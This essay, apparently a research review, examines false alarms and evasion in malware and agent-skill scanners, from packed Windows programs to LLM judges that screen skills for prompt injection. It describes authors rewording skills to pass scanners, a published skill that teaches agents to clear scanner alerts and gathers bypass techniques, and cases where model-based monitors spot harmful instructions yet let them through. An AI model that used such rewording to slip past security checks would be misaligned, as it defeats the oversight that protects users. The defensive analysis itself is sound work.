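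*When Malware is Packin' Heat*, by Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, reviews earlier work and reports that researchers have repeatedly shown that altered wording and packaging can lower detection by static scanners. A scanner might respond by treating unreadable code as suspicious, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) suggests that obfuscation may itself be an indicator of malware. This can't help with a file whose new names read naturally, and it can help with obfuscated files only if obfuscation is much more common in malicious than in harmless software.

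### Packed Windows programs

The best evidence on this comes from *packing*. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores the original when the program runs. Companies pack their products to make them smaller or harder to copy, and malware authors do it to hide their code from scanners.

A simple test for packing measures the file's entropy. Each byte of a file has one of 256 values. If *p(i)* is the share of bytes with value *i*, the entropy in bits is:

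```
H = −Σ p(i) × log2 p(i)
```

A file's entropy is 0 if it repeats a single byte value and 8, the maximum, if all 256 values are equally common. *ViPER* (Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites early research that found values above 7 in packed or encrypted parts of programs, and some tools adopted 7 as a threshold. But compression removes repetition, so any well-compressed data comes close to 8. *ViPER* also cites a later evaluation in which the threshold produced too many false positives, because archives, installers and media files exceed it too.

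A perfect test for packing would not solve the problem, because harmless programs are often packed. The table gives figures from three collections. Aghakhani and colleagues report the first two, one of them from an earlier study, and Qaiser and colleagues report the third. The last column shows how much learning that a program is packed would multiply the odds that it is malicious.

| Collection | Malicious programs packed | Harmless programs packed | Effect on the odds |
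|---|---|---|---|
| Software downloads, 2014 | 58% | 54% | × 1.07 |
| A security company's samples, 2015–2018 | 75% | up to 50% | × 1.5 or more |
| 200,000 programs, published in 2026 | 76.2% | 73.1% | × 1.04 |

Qaiser and colleagues counted installers as packed, which probably raised the share of harmless programs they reported as packed. Packing is weak evidence of malware even in the middle row, which is the most favourable to the test.

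Commercial scanners nevertheless treated it as strong evidence. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues took harmless and malicious programs, packed them with ten different packers, and submitted 6,000 of each kind per packer to VirusTotal. They looked at six antivirus engines that, according to their makers, used machine learning on files without running them. These are the results for UPX, a popular packer:

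| Engine | Harmless programs flagged | Malicious programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| 3 | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 66.9% |
| 6 | 85.5% | 86.0% |

Across all ten packers, the engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs. In each of the 60 combinations of engine and packer, the rates for harmless and malicious programs were within two percentage points of each other, so the results were about as informative as flagging programs at random.

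A smaller test confirms that packing caused the alerts. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida, a packer that software companies use to protect their products. More than ten antivirus tools flagged 564 of them. These programs come with Windows, so it is unlikely that so many tools would have flagged them unpacked.

The engines probably learned this from their training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, it flagged many harmless programs that were packed. They then trained another on harmless programs packed with one group of packers and malware packed with a different group. It learned to label anything from the first group harmless and anything from the second malicious, regardless of what the program did.

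The classifier did considerably better when its training data had the same packers represented among harmless and malicious programs. Its false positive rate was then 9.7%, and it missed 5.3% of the malware. But the improvement did not always extend to unfamiliar packers. The researchers left each of nine packers out of training in turn and tested the classifier on programs packed with it. The false positive rate was between 5% and 17% for six of the packers, but 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three.

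False alarms of this kind can also perpetuate themselves. Researchers often use VirusTotal's results to decide which programs in a training set are malicious. If the engines flag packed harmless programs, those programs enter the set as malware, and a classifier trained on it learns to make the same mistake.

More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted, at least in research classifiers. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained classifiers on datasets in which all the malware was packed and the packed share of harmless programs ranged from none to all. They judged that 85% to 90% of the features that mattered most to the classifiers' decisions were traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text, rather than signs of malicious behaviour. However, most of their data came from the 2020 study by Aghakhani and colleagues, so they were partly re-examining the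 same programs.

### Minified and encoded code

Web developers often *minify* JavaScript, removing spaces and shortening names so that pages load faster. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) cites a survey of the 100,000 most popular websites in which 38% of scripts were minified and less than 1% obfuscated in other ways. A rule against short, meaningless names would therefore flag a large share of the scripts on popular websites.

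A rule that could tell minified code from other obfuscated code would raise far fewer alerts, but those alerts could still be wrong. *ScriptNet* (2019) describes an earlier study that compared harmless and malicious obfuscated scripts and concluded that obfuscation alone can't identify malicious JavaScript.

Language models can also mistake harmless code for malware because it is encoded or obfuscated. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report that a model flagged `@kittycad/lib`, a harmless JavaScript package with more than 5,000 downloads a week, because it contained code written in Base64. They also cite a study in which an obfuscated string consistently caused false alarms, although it only printed "Hello, World!" when decoded and run.

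It makes more sense to decode such text and judge what it contains. YARA can do a little of this. According to its documentation, a rule can search for the Base64 forms of a chosen phrase, which is much narrower than flagging everything that resembles Base64. The system that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built goes further, removing layers of encoding until it recognises no more, then passing the result to a language model. On 512 large package files, this reduced the share of malware that the models missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. That figure doesn't show how many false alarms decoding would prevent. The researchers are all affiliated with Socket, a company that sells package scanning.

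A catalogue can also forbid obfuscation, as PyPI does. An alert then only has to show that the package is obfuscated, and its author can fix the problem by publishing readable code. This rule is reasonable for a catalogue of open-source packages, but a company that packs its product to prevent copying would not accept it.

### The case for catching only low-effort attacks

The PyPI administrators whom Vu and colleagues interviewed believed that a sophisticated attacker could always get past automatic checks, and they had little interest in an arms race. They wanted a check that would remove frequent, low-effort attacks and leave them time for other security work. If that is the aim, a signature can still be useful even though attackers could rewrite their code to avoid it.

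There is good evidence that much malware is low-effort. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 6,420 malicious npm releases in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* and found that 80.3% used none of eight kinds of evasion. The true share may be lower, since the collection contains only malware that somebody discovered. But a check for plain, repetitive malware would still have plenty to find, and a scanner that relied on signs of evasion would miss at least four fifths of the malware in this collection.

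Guo and colleagues attribute the lack of evasion to npm not requiring scans before publication. If they are right, the 80.3% figure reflects attackers who had little reason to evade detection, and it might fall if npm required such scans.

Malware can also become harder to detect without any obfuscation. One machine-learning detector in the study caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of that from 2023. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to attackers who had begun to write shorter, simpler code that resembled ordinary packages.

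Any check with this limited aim will let some malicious software through. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that remained unblocked on ClawHub, which scans its skills. Five misses among tens of thousands of skills could occur whether the scanner removes most low-effort malware or very little.

The administrators' argument is a reason to tolerate missed malware, but not false alarms. They could accept a check that missed most attacks, as Cisco's fixed rules did in the trial by Yang and colleagues, if nearly all its alerts were right. Narrow signatures come closest to this, because they can catch repeated copies of known malware while flagging almost no harmless software. The argument does not justify a rule that flags 49 of 60 harmless skills, or an engine that flags anything packed. Those tools mostly burden honest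 authors, and a determined attacker may evade them anyway.

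## The argument that name-based scanning rewards renaming

When a broad rule flags a harmless skill, the author can appeal, wait for someone to correct the rule, or change the words that set it off. Changing the words is often quickest. This suggests an argument against name-based scanning:

1. The scanner responds to wording.
2. An author can change the wording without changing what the software does.
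3. A flag costs the author something.
4. Authors can learn what triggers a flag.
5. So the flagged wording becomes rarer, but the software is no safer.

The first four statements are the premises. Each is true of some scanners and some authors, so how far the conclusion holds depends on the scanner and the author.

### Wording and behaviour

Some scanners respond to wording. *SkillGate* (2026) tested two pattern-based scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files and found that both reacted to security vocabulary in ordinary documentation. One of them, ClawVet, would have blocked about half the files.

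But a scanner can also judge what a skill does. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes such a detector. When a language model paraphrased every sentence in 200 malicious skills but left the commands and code unchanged, the detector's recall changed by at most one percentage point. The argument therefore applies to lexical rules, not to all automated scanning.

Renaming `steal_rate` takes almost no effort, but some wording can't be changed without defeating its purpose. An impostor package needs a name that people will mistake for another, and a skill needs a description that leads agents to load it for the right tasks. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam message that links to malware. The spammer could remove the link, but would then have no reason to send the message. Rules about such text are hard to evade by rewording, but this objection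 to the argument doesn't apply to rules about function names.

### Whether authors respond

A flag can harm a skill's publisher. According to *Moderation and Account Safety*, from OpenClaw, the project behind the ClawHub catalogue, ClawHub may hide a flagged skill, hide the publisher's later releases until someone reviews them, and ban accounts for severe abuse. A user called opensaysmeclaw-afk reported that ClawHub had blocked a security company's scanner as malware, and that it could not be installed even with the option for overriding warnings.

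Still, people often don't respond to such incentives. Four fifths of the malicious npm releases that Guo and colleagues examined used no evasion. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) makes the same point about ordinary people. If everyone responded perfectly to a cut-off, those just below it would move up to it, leaving a gap below and a cluster at the cut-off. American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best loans, yet a 2003 dataset shows no jump in the number of scores at 620. The review site Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just below a rounding threshold has a reason to post fake reviews, but there is no significant jump at those thresholds either.

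Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite earlier research that did find a jump in New York's high school exam results. Teachers marked the papers and could push a score just over the pass mark. The jump disappeared after the state reformed marking in 2012. The teachers knew the rule exactly and had more control over the result than the borrowers and restaurants did.

Skill authors are more like the teachers, because they can run many scanners on their own files, see the result within seconds or minutes, and edit until the alert goes away. So they probably adapt more than borrowers do, at least once they know a scanner has flagged their files.

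### Hiding or changing the rules

ClawHub helps authors learn the rules rather than trying to hide them, which is fair to honest authors but also helps dishonest ones. OpenClaw says a finding usually comes with the reason for it, the content that caused it and a recommendation. If ClawHub blocks a version as malicious, its author can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload a new version.

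Hiding the rules might not work better. Hardt and colleagues warn that secret rules may leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German campaign in which members of the public donated data to help reverse-engineer a secret credit-scoring system.

Ghalme and colleagues also show that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. They compare the errors a gaming-resistant rule makes when people know the rule with those it makes when people have to guess it. People who guess slightly wrong may change the wrong things, so some qualified applicants are rejected who would have passed under a public rule. The operator can also no longer predict what people will do. The secret rule still did better in some cases, so these results don't justify publishing everything. But in an experiment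 with loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to learn from. A lone skill author may be at a similar disadvantage to a company that publishes hundreds of skills.

Changing the rules is more promising because a new rule can catch software that passed under the old one, provided the operator scans it again. Software authors can respond to the new rule, but they have to do so each time the rules change.

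### Rewording that helps

The weakest part of the argument is its conclusion that the software is no safer after authors respond to alerts. ClawHub's audits mainly check whether the parts of a skill are consistent with one another. Suppose a skill uses a password without declaring it. If the author adds the declaration, the skill behaves as before, but users now know what they are agreeing to. Other alerts lead authors to change the code, for example by adding the assertions that Pigweed recommends for false alarms.

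Alerts on harmless skills may also point to real weaknesses. *SkillSecurer* (2026) ran its scanner on 130 skills that were probably harmless and flagged 45 of them, with 87 findings in all. Three evaluators from a pool of four judged each finding, and a majority upheld 74 as unintentional weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. An author who only reworded such a skill would hide the weakness instead of fixing it.

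Not every change to a package improves it, however. In *False positive*, iret77 complained that ClawHub still flagged a skill after its author had moved all its scripts to another site. The published package now contained only documentation, including instructions to install from that site. ClawHub had less to check, but users could end up running much the same software.

Authors are more likely to make real improvements if these are easier than a cosmetic change. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers people who can either improve or game the test. If a single test decides everything and gaming costs less than improving, no rule can give them a reason to improve. Repeated tests help because an improvement lasts. The effective cost of improving is then its ordinary cost multiplied by 1 − βγ, where β reflects how much people care about the future, γ reflects how much of an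 improvement they keep, and both are below 1. If improving costs 3, gaming costs 1, and β and γ are both 0.9, the effective cost of improving is 0.57, so a well-designed series of tests could make improvement the better choice.

A renamed function keeps passing the same rule, so repeated scans give its author no new reason to improve the code. A scanner whose rules change would give authors more reason to do so, because they would have to keep renaming, while a real fix might also satisfy the new rules.

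### The strategic classification model

Hardt and colleagues turn the incentive into a game with two players. The first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting items. The second sees the rule and may alter an item before submitting it, at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the second player and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. If *x* is the original item and *y* is the cheapest version that would pass, the player makes the change when:

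```
cost(x, y) < 2
```

Suppose a skill's author loses 0.1 units of utility by renaming `steal_rate` and 5 by removing the skill's main feature. The author will rename if that clears the flag, but will accept the flag if clearing it requires removing the feature.

The first player wants the decision to fit the item as it was before any changes. In Hardt and colleagues' example, a school might admit pupils partly by how many books they have at home, because pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents could then fill an attic with unread books without improving the child's ability. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the assumption that such changes never affect the correct decision, and allows for both gaming and real improvement in the same model.

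In the original model, if every author can reach some passing text at a cost below 2, everyone passes, whatever the details of the rule. A rule about words that are free to change therefore does no better than accepting everything or rejecting everything. In a catalogue where 1% of the skills are malicious, accepting everything would be right 99% of the time and catch no malware. To do better, the rule has to depend on something that costs malicious authors more than 2 to change.

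The operator can also raise the expected cost of renaming by checking for it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can either earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or lie about savings at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught lying ends up 2 worse off than one who gets away with it. If the lender catches 5% of lies, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

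A catalogue could similarly check whether a skill's description matches what the skill does. This would deter authors who misdescribe their skills, but not someone who renames a harmless baseball function, because the description would still be accurate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also warn against checking too much, since checks sometimes flag honest people.

### Who rewords?

The model treats all authors alike, but the effect on a scanner depends on which authors reword their skills. In a hypothetical catalogue of 1,000 skills, 10 are malicious, and a lexical rule flags 9 of those and 170 of the 990 harmless ones, so about 5% of its alerts are correct. That share isn't unusually low, since *Do Not Mention This to the User* puts the precision of Cisco's scanner at 1.1% at most.

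Now suppose that 80% of the flagged authors in one or both groups reword their skills and pass. The averages are:

| Who rewords | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 170 | 5% | 90% |
| 80% of honest authors | 9 | 34 | 21% | 90% |
| 80% of both groups | 1.8 | 34 | 5% | 18% |
| 80% of malicious authors | 1.8 | 170 | 1% | 18% |

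If only honest authors reword, the scanner becomes more useful because it catches as much malware as before and raises a fifth as many false alarms. Precision rises whenever honest authors reword at a higher rate than malicious ones, while recall depends only on how many malicious authors reword.

Renaming by honest authors does not necessarily make anyone less safe. It can still do harm if the new names are less informative or hide a weakness worth fixing. Honest authors who publish advice on clearing alerts may also teach attackers how to pass scans by rewording.

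The operator can't easily tell which row of the table applies. If only honest authors reword, the number of alerts falls from 179 to 43. If malicious authors do too, it falls to about 36. These totals are similar, but the scanner still catches nine malicious skills in the first case and about two in the second. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to review the alerts and also look for malware among the skills that passed.

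Apparently nobody has measured how many honest or malicious authors reword. Attackers do sometimes adapt. Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub after the catalogue introduced scanning, and it reports that one of them used a method to evade the scanners. This is a guess, but honest authors probably have more reason than attackers to respond to a particular alert, because they want to keep their names and users.

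### Goodhart's law

The argument is a case of *Goodhart's law*. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers start using it for control. A word may be more common in malware than in other software, but once a catalogue blocks skills that contain it, authors have a reason to avoid it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways a measure can fail to serve its goal, based on Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. *Regressional* failures arise because the measure is imperfectly related to the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. *Extremal* failures arise when people push a measure so far that it no longer behaves as it did in ordinary cases. In *causal* failures, changing the measure doesn't change the goal because the measure never caused it. In *adversarial* failures,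 someone manipulates the measure for their own ends.

An honest rename is closest to a causal failure. The word "steal" may be correlated with theft but doesn't cause it, so removing the word doesn't prevent thefts. An attacker's rename causes an adversarial failure, and it is the only one of the two that makes the scanner miss malware.

The collapse is not inevitable. In the second row of the table, the flagged word becomes a better sign of malice after honest authors stop using it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) discusses a standard economic model in which manipulation loses no information, because the people whom the decision-maker wants to favour also find it easier to look good. If honest authors could drop suspicious wording more easily than attackers could, the wording would still separate the two groups.

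Their own model describes the less fortunate case, in which people differ in their ability to game the system for reasons unrelated to what the decision-maker wants to know:

```
x = η + m × β × γ
```

Here *x* is what the decision-maker sees, *η* is what it would have seen if nobody had a reason to game, *β* is the weight it gives the data, *m* is how easy the data are to manipulate, and *γ* is the person's gaming ability. If everyone had the same ability, the decision-maker could subtract the effect of gaming. Because abilities differ, a high *x* may mean a high *η* or a skilled gamer, and raising *β* makes it harder to tell which.

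A decision-maker might respond by collecting new data and adjusting the weight until it fits the behaviour it produces. In one of Frankel and Kartik's illustrations, the weight settles at 0.7. They prove that a somewhat lower weight, say 0.6, gives more accurate decisions. New data would then always seem to justify a higher weight, but the decision-maker has to resist raising it because that would bring back the gaming.

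A scanner that adds up points could follow this advice by giving a suspicious word fewer points than past data seem to support. Sending flagged skills to a reviewer instead of blocking them would have a similar effect, since authors would gain less by rewording. The model fits only loosely, though, because it assumes that a decision varies smoothly with the data, while a lexical rule either matches or doesn't.

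### Two responses by honest authors

Snyk, a security company, makes a scanner for agent skills, and a developer called samber has published a skill that teaches an agent to clear the scanner's alerts. The instructions, reproduced in Remote OpenClaw's *snyk-agent-scan Compliance*, have the agent make one change, rerun the scanner, and keep the change only if the number of alerts falls. The skill's page in the skills.sh catalogue, *snyk-agent-scan-compliance* (2026), records about 5,100 installations and dates its first appearance there to 10 April 2026.

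Some of the advice makes skills safer, such as the recommendation to *pin* versions, which means naming the exact version of a package instead of asking for the latest. If an attacker later takes over the package and publishes a harmful release, a pinned skill won't install it automatically. Other advice changes only how the text presents an instruction, so the agent may still do the same thing. The method counts both kinds of change as successes if the alert disappears.

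The skill also tells authors to restructure the text when an alert is probably false, on the grounds that the scanner's rule protects real users and that restructuring is safer than assuming the scanner is wrong. That makes sense for an author who isn't sure. But new wording alone doesn't protect anyone, whether the alert is true or false. The skill also invites users to contribute any new bypass technique they discover, which could make it as useful to an attacker as to an honest author.

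A public Snyk alert gives skills.sh's *scientific-writing* (2026) a medium-risk warning because the skill has an agent search public databases and papers on the web, which might contain prompt injections. Snyk gives a risk score and explains its reasons in prose, so the scanner seems to do more than match words. The warning is accurate, but searching the literature is part of the skill's purpose. Rewording the skill might remove the warning, but the risk would remain as long as the agent still did the search.

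The maintainers of another collection kept their flagged wording and explained the alerts. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection, a library of 163 skills for researchers. K-Dense (2026), the company that maintains it, announced in April that it had begun running Cisco's scanner on the library and publishing the results.

The August 2026 report lists 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Of the critical findings, 28 came from three rules that fire when a package both reads an environment variable, where programs often keep access keys, and contacts the network. A skill that steals a key would do both, but so would one that, like ClawCall's, uses its own key to log in to its own service. K-Dense's published triage document, which records what the maintainers found when they checked the alerts, describes this pattern as a systematic source of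 false positives.

The document doesn't settle all 34 cases. It covers an earlier scan, from July, in which the maintainers checked 33 critical findings and concluded that none was a real problem. They had not yet checked the August findings individually, so the 28 are probable false positives, judged by their pattern. Kassis and colleagues left a fourth, similar rule out of that count because one of its findings had been genuine and the maintainers had fixed it. An author trying to silence every alert would have had less reason to leave that rule out.

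K-Dense is judging its own work, and a dishonest publisher could also write a reassuring document. But readers can compare K-Dense's stated reasons with the code and examine the original wording, which remains in place. The document also gives Cisco evidence for improving the three rules, which would help other authors, whereas rewording the skills would have left the rules as they were.

This openness can lead to worse reviews. In May 2026, Gearscope's *Scientific Agent Skills* gave the library three out of five. The review praised the documentation but advised readers to install selectively, citing 68 critical findings and failed safety checks for 107 of 138 skills. An author who had quietly reworded the skills might have avoided that warning. Catalogues could reduce the temptation to reword by showing the author's explanation beside the alert and removing the alert once a reviewer confirms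 that it is false. ClawHub already lifts holds on skills after confirmed false alerts, but rewording may still get a skill back into the listings faster than waiting for a reviewer.

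## Whether language models depend less on names

A lexical rule responds only to words, but a language model can read a whole skill and consider whether an operation fits the skill's purpose. Security companies and researchers have therefore proposed replacing or supplementing lexical rules with an *LLM judge*, a large language model that reads an item and gives a security verdict. If the judge based its verdict on what the software does, renaming a function would not change that verdict.

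Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) argues for this with the example of "shell access", permission to run commands on the user's computer. A skill that deploys software may need shell access, but a recipe finder has no good reason to ask for it. A rule that searches for the phrase must flag both or neither, while a model can compare the request with the skill's purpose. Snyk also wrote a harmful test skill that posed as a deployment tool and sent the name of the user's computer to a remote server. A community scanner called Skill Defender passed the test skill but reported 20 findings in its own files, which list the patterns it searches for.

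Snyk recommends its own scanner, which uses a language model, but gives no error rates for it. A single test skill that Snyk made itself can't show how often pattern-based scanners fail. A scanner that considers a skill's purpose can still raise unhelpful alerts, as Snyk's warning about the scientific-writing skill showed.

### Rules and models on the same skills

Yang and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they ran both kinds of scanner on the same 1,477 skills. Their main measure was F1, calculated as follows:

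```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Every run that used a language model scored higher than all four scanners that ran on rules alone. The 12 runs with a model scored between 0.793 and 0.943, while the rules-only scanners scored between 0.139 and 0.771. The ranges in the table cover three models: Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4.

| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
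|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's engine, rules only | 7.4% | 0% | 0.139 |
| Cisco, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.501 |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.636 |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 |
| Cisco with a model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% | 0.885–0.919 |
| SkillSpector with a model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% | 0.793–0.902 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% | 0.864–0.898 |
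| skill-vetter | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% | 0.879–0.943 |

The best rule-based scanner, skillscan-security, had an F1 of 0.771, which makes it look better than it was. Since 60% of the skills were malicious, a scanner that flagged everything would have had a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75, which is almost as high.

Language models helped most with detecting harmful instructions written in prose. In one of the seven collections, the attacks are in ordinary language instead of code. Cisco's rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills in that collection, and adding Qwen3.6 to the scanner raised this to 96.8%.

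But adding a model to Cisco's scanner also increased its false alarms, from 71 to between 98 and 105. The model can add findings or raise their severity, but it can't remove findings from the rules. A mistaken match on `re.compile()` would remain in the report even if the model analyzed the code correctly. SkillSpector instead has a model review all the findings, including those from the rules, and discard any it can't confirm. Its false alarms fell from 102 to 41 with Qwen3.6 and to 61 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-5.4 they rose to 131, because the model added more false findings than it removed.

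Even the best run, Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, would produce mostly false alarms in a catalogue with little malware. It caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If 1% of skills were malicious, about 13% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 3% for Cisco's rules.

The same combination did much worse on SkillSafetyBench, a collection that Yang and colleagues had kept out of the main trial. It missed an average of 109 of the 154 malicious skills, while GPT-5.4 missed 52 with the same instructions.

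Individual verdicts also vary from run to run. The researchers ran each model-based scanner three times with Qwen3.6. On the skills from *Do Not Mention This to the User*, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts for 64.3%, SkillSpector for 57.4% and Cisco's scanner for 16.3%. These are unusually hard cases, since all the harmless skills among them had once been labelled malicious. The overall F1 scores changed much less because errors in one run largely offset errors in another, but that doesn't help an author whose skill passes one scan and fails the next.

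### Why malicious skills got through

Yang and colleagues also read each scanner's reports and logs to find out why it had missed malicious skills. The table leaves out skills that were mislabelled and a few other special cases. It counts each run separately, so a skill that a scanner missed with all three models counts three times.

| | Harmful content not found | Found, but skill not blocked |
|---|---|---|
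| Rules only | 1,602 (84%) | 310 (16%) |
| With a model | 263 (22%) | 934 (78%) |

The rules mostly failed because nothing in the skill matched them. In 482 of the 1,602 cases, the harmful content was an instruction in ordinary prose, and in the other 1,120 the scanner had no suitable rule or its rule didn't fit the code.

Scanners that used a language model usually detected the harmful content but still let the skill pass. They rated the danger too low to trigger a block in 350 cases, and identified the harmful content but dismissed it in 475. For example, AI-Infra-Guard detected that a financial skill told agents to bias their valuations of companies, but classed this as a compliance issue outside its scope. Skill-vetter detected that another skill would download and run unverified code, but advised users to remove that step or check the code instead of blocking the skill.

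In the remaining 109 cases, SkillSpector's rules had blocked the skill and the model's review lifted the block. Letting a model withdraw findings has this drawback, but it also removed many false alarms, so preventing it would not obviously improve the scanner.

A model that is better at interpreting text would do little to prevent skill-vetter's mistake about the unverified code, because the model had already identified the danger and described the remedy. It needed a clearer policy on which dangers should stop an installation.

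### Using rules to choose what a model reads

A scanner can also use rules to choose passages and leave the verdict to a model. *SkillGate* describes a system that does this in five steps:

1. It intercepts a skill before the agent loads it and extracts the text.
2. It searches the text for 530 patterns, most of them derived from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. If nothing matches, the skill passes and the model never sees it.
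3. If something matches, the system copies the match with 500 characters on either side. It sends up to 20 such passages to GPT-5.4-mini, along with the skill's name and location.
4. The model labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. By default, the system blocks the skill if the label is "malicious" and the confidence is at least 0.7. It quarantines suspicious skills, or only warns about them if the model's confidence is below 0.5.

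A match therefore doesn't count as an accusation, as it did for the baseball file. It only determines what the model will read.

The researchers tested the system on 1,500 harmless skills and 150 malicious ones. The patterns alone matched 135 of the malicious skills, a recall of 90%, and 406 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 27.1%. When the model made the decision, recall fell to 76.9% and the false positive rate fell to 1.13%, or about 17 skills. A pattern match alone multiplied the odds that a skill was malicious by about 3, much like an alert from Cisco's rules in the trial by Yang and colleagues. An alert from the full system multiplied them by about 68. If 1% of skills were malicious, about 41% of the full system's alerts would be correct.

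Selecting passages also saved money, because the model processed only 540 of the 1,650 skills and received 77% less text than if it had read every file in full. When it read every file in full, the false positive rate rose to 1.76% and recall rose only to 80.4%, so it still missed about a fifth of the malicious skills.

On the same skills, the rule-based ClawVet caught 89.3% of the malware, more than SkillGate did, but had a false positive rate of 50.4%. Cisco's rules caught 47.3%, with a false positive rate of 17.4%. Counting only findings of high or critical severity, Cisco's rules had a false positive rate of 1.27%, close to SkillGate's, but caught 6.7% of the malware.

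They also tested Cisco's scanner with the same model that SkillGate used, and it caught only 18% of the malware. This result is weak evidence about Cisco's scanner in general. Yang and colleagues ran the scanner on skills from what appears to be the same collection, and its F1 was 0.927, which means it caught at least 86% of the malware. They used a different model, Qwen3.6, and blocked skills on high-severity findings, whereas the SkillGate test counted only critical ones. These settings may have affected the results more than the scanner's design did.

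*SkillGate* assumes that attackers don't know the system is in use and haven't inspected its rules, although the rules are public. Its results therefore don't show how the system would perform against authors who adapt. A skill that matches none of the patterns never reaches the model, so authors still have some reason to change their wording. The operator can instead have the model review every file, at a higher cost.

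The malicious skills were handmade examples, not malware found in public catalogues. The number of false alarms ranged from 7 to 24 across the three runs, possibly because the provider updated the model during the three weeks of testing.

### Adding evidence from running the skill

*The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a system that runs a skill before judging it. Claude Opus 4.8 carries out the skill's safe steps in a sandbox for up to five minutes, while the system records commands, network traffic and file changes. The system also records the dangerous steps that the model skips. A group of language models then weighs these records together with rule matches and the skill's text.

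On 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, this system and Cisco's scanner each caught 68 of the malicious ones. The new system flagged five harmless skills and Cisco's flagged 40. Cisco's scanner was already using a small model, Qwen3 8B, so the test didn't compare models with rules alone. Cisco's scanner did better without that model, catching 73 malicious skills and flagging 33 harmless ones. The new system used much larger models, including one with 122 billion parameters that made the final decision.

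A second experiment kept the new system's models the same and changed only the evidence they received:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the skill | 54 | 21 |
| Text and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Text and records of the run | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Given only the text, even these large models flagged more than a third of the harmless skills. Adding records of the run improved the results most, so a judge's evidence may matter as much as its ability to read. However, the records include Claude Opus 4.8's own account of what it did and refused to do, so some of the improvement may have come from consulting a second capable model rather than from observing the skill's behaviour.

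### Renaming things in unchanged programs

None of these trials changed the names in a skill while keeping its behaviour the same, so they can't show how much a judge depends on names. The SkillScreen detector performed well on paraphrased prose, but that test didn't change the code.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of names directly in an experiment called Face/Off. They consistently renamed the functions, parameters and variables in existing programs and checked that nothing else changed. Some versions used placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and others used misleading names borrowed from an unrelated program. A model that relied only on a program's structure would do equally well on every version.

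In one task, where guessing would score 50%, a model had to decide whether a short description matched a program. Misleading names reduced the accuracy of all four large models by 17 to 23 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 88.3% with the original names to 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with misleading names.

A poor score with misleading names could simply mean that the model needed good names to understand the program. To rule this out, the researchers gave each model two descriptions, one of the program and one of the program that had supplied the misleading names. These are the shares of correct choices:

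| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did about as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could choose the correct description using the rest of the code. They did much worse when the names suggested the other description. They seem to have given those names more weight than evidence they could otherwise use.

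The same thing happened when models had to finish a program. One program measured how far a set of numbers spread around its average. When this program was given names from another program about odd and even numbers, GPT-3.5-turbo finished it by counting odd and even numbers, although the existing code calculated an average.

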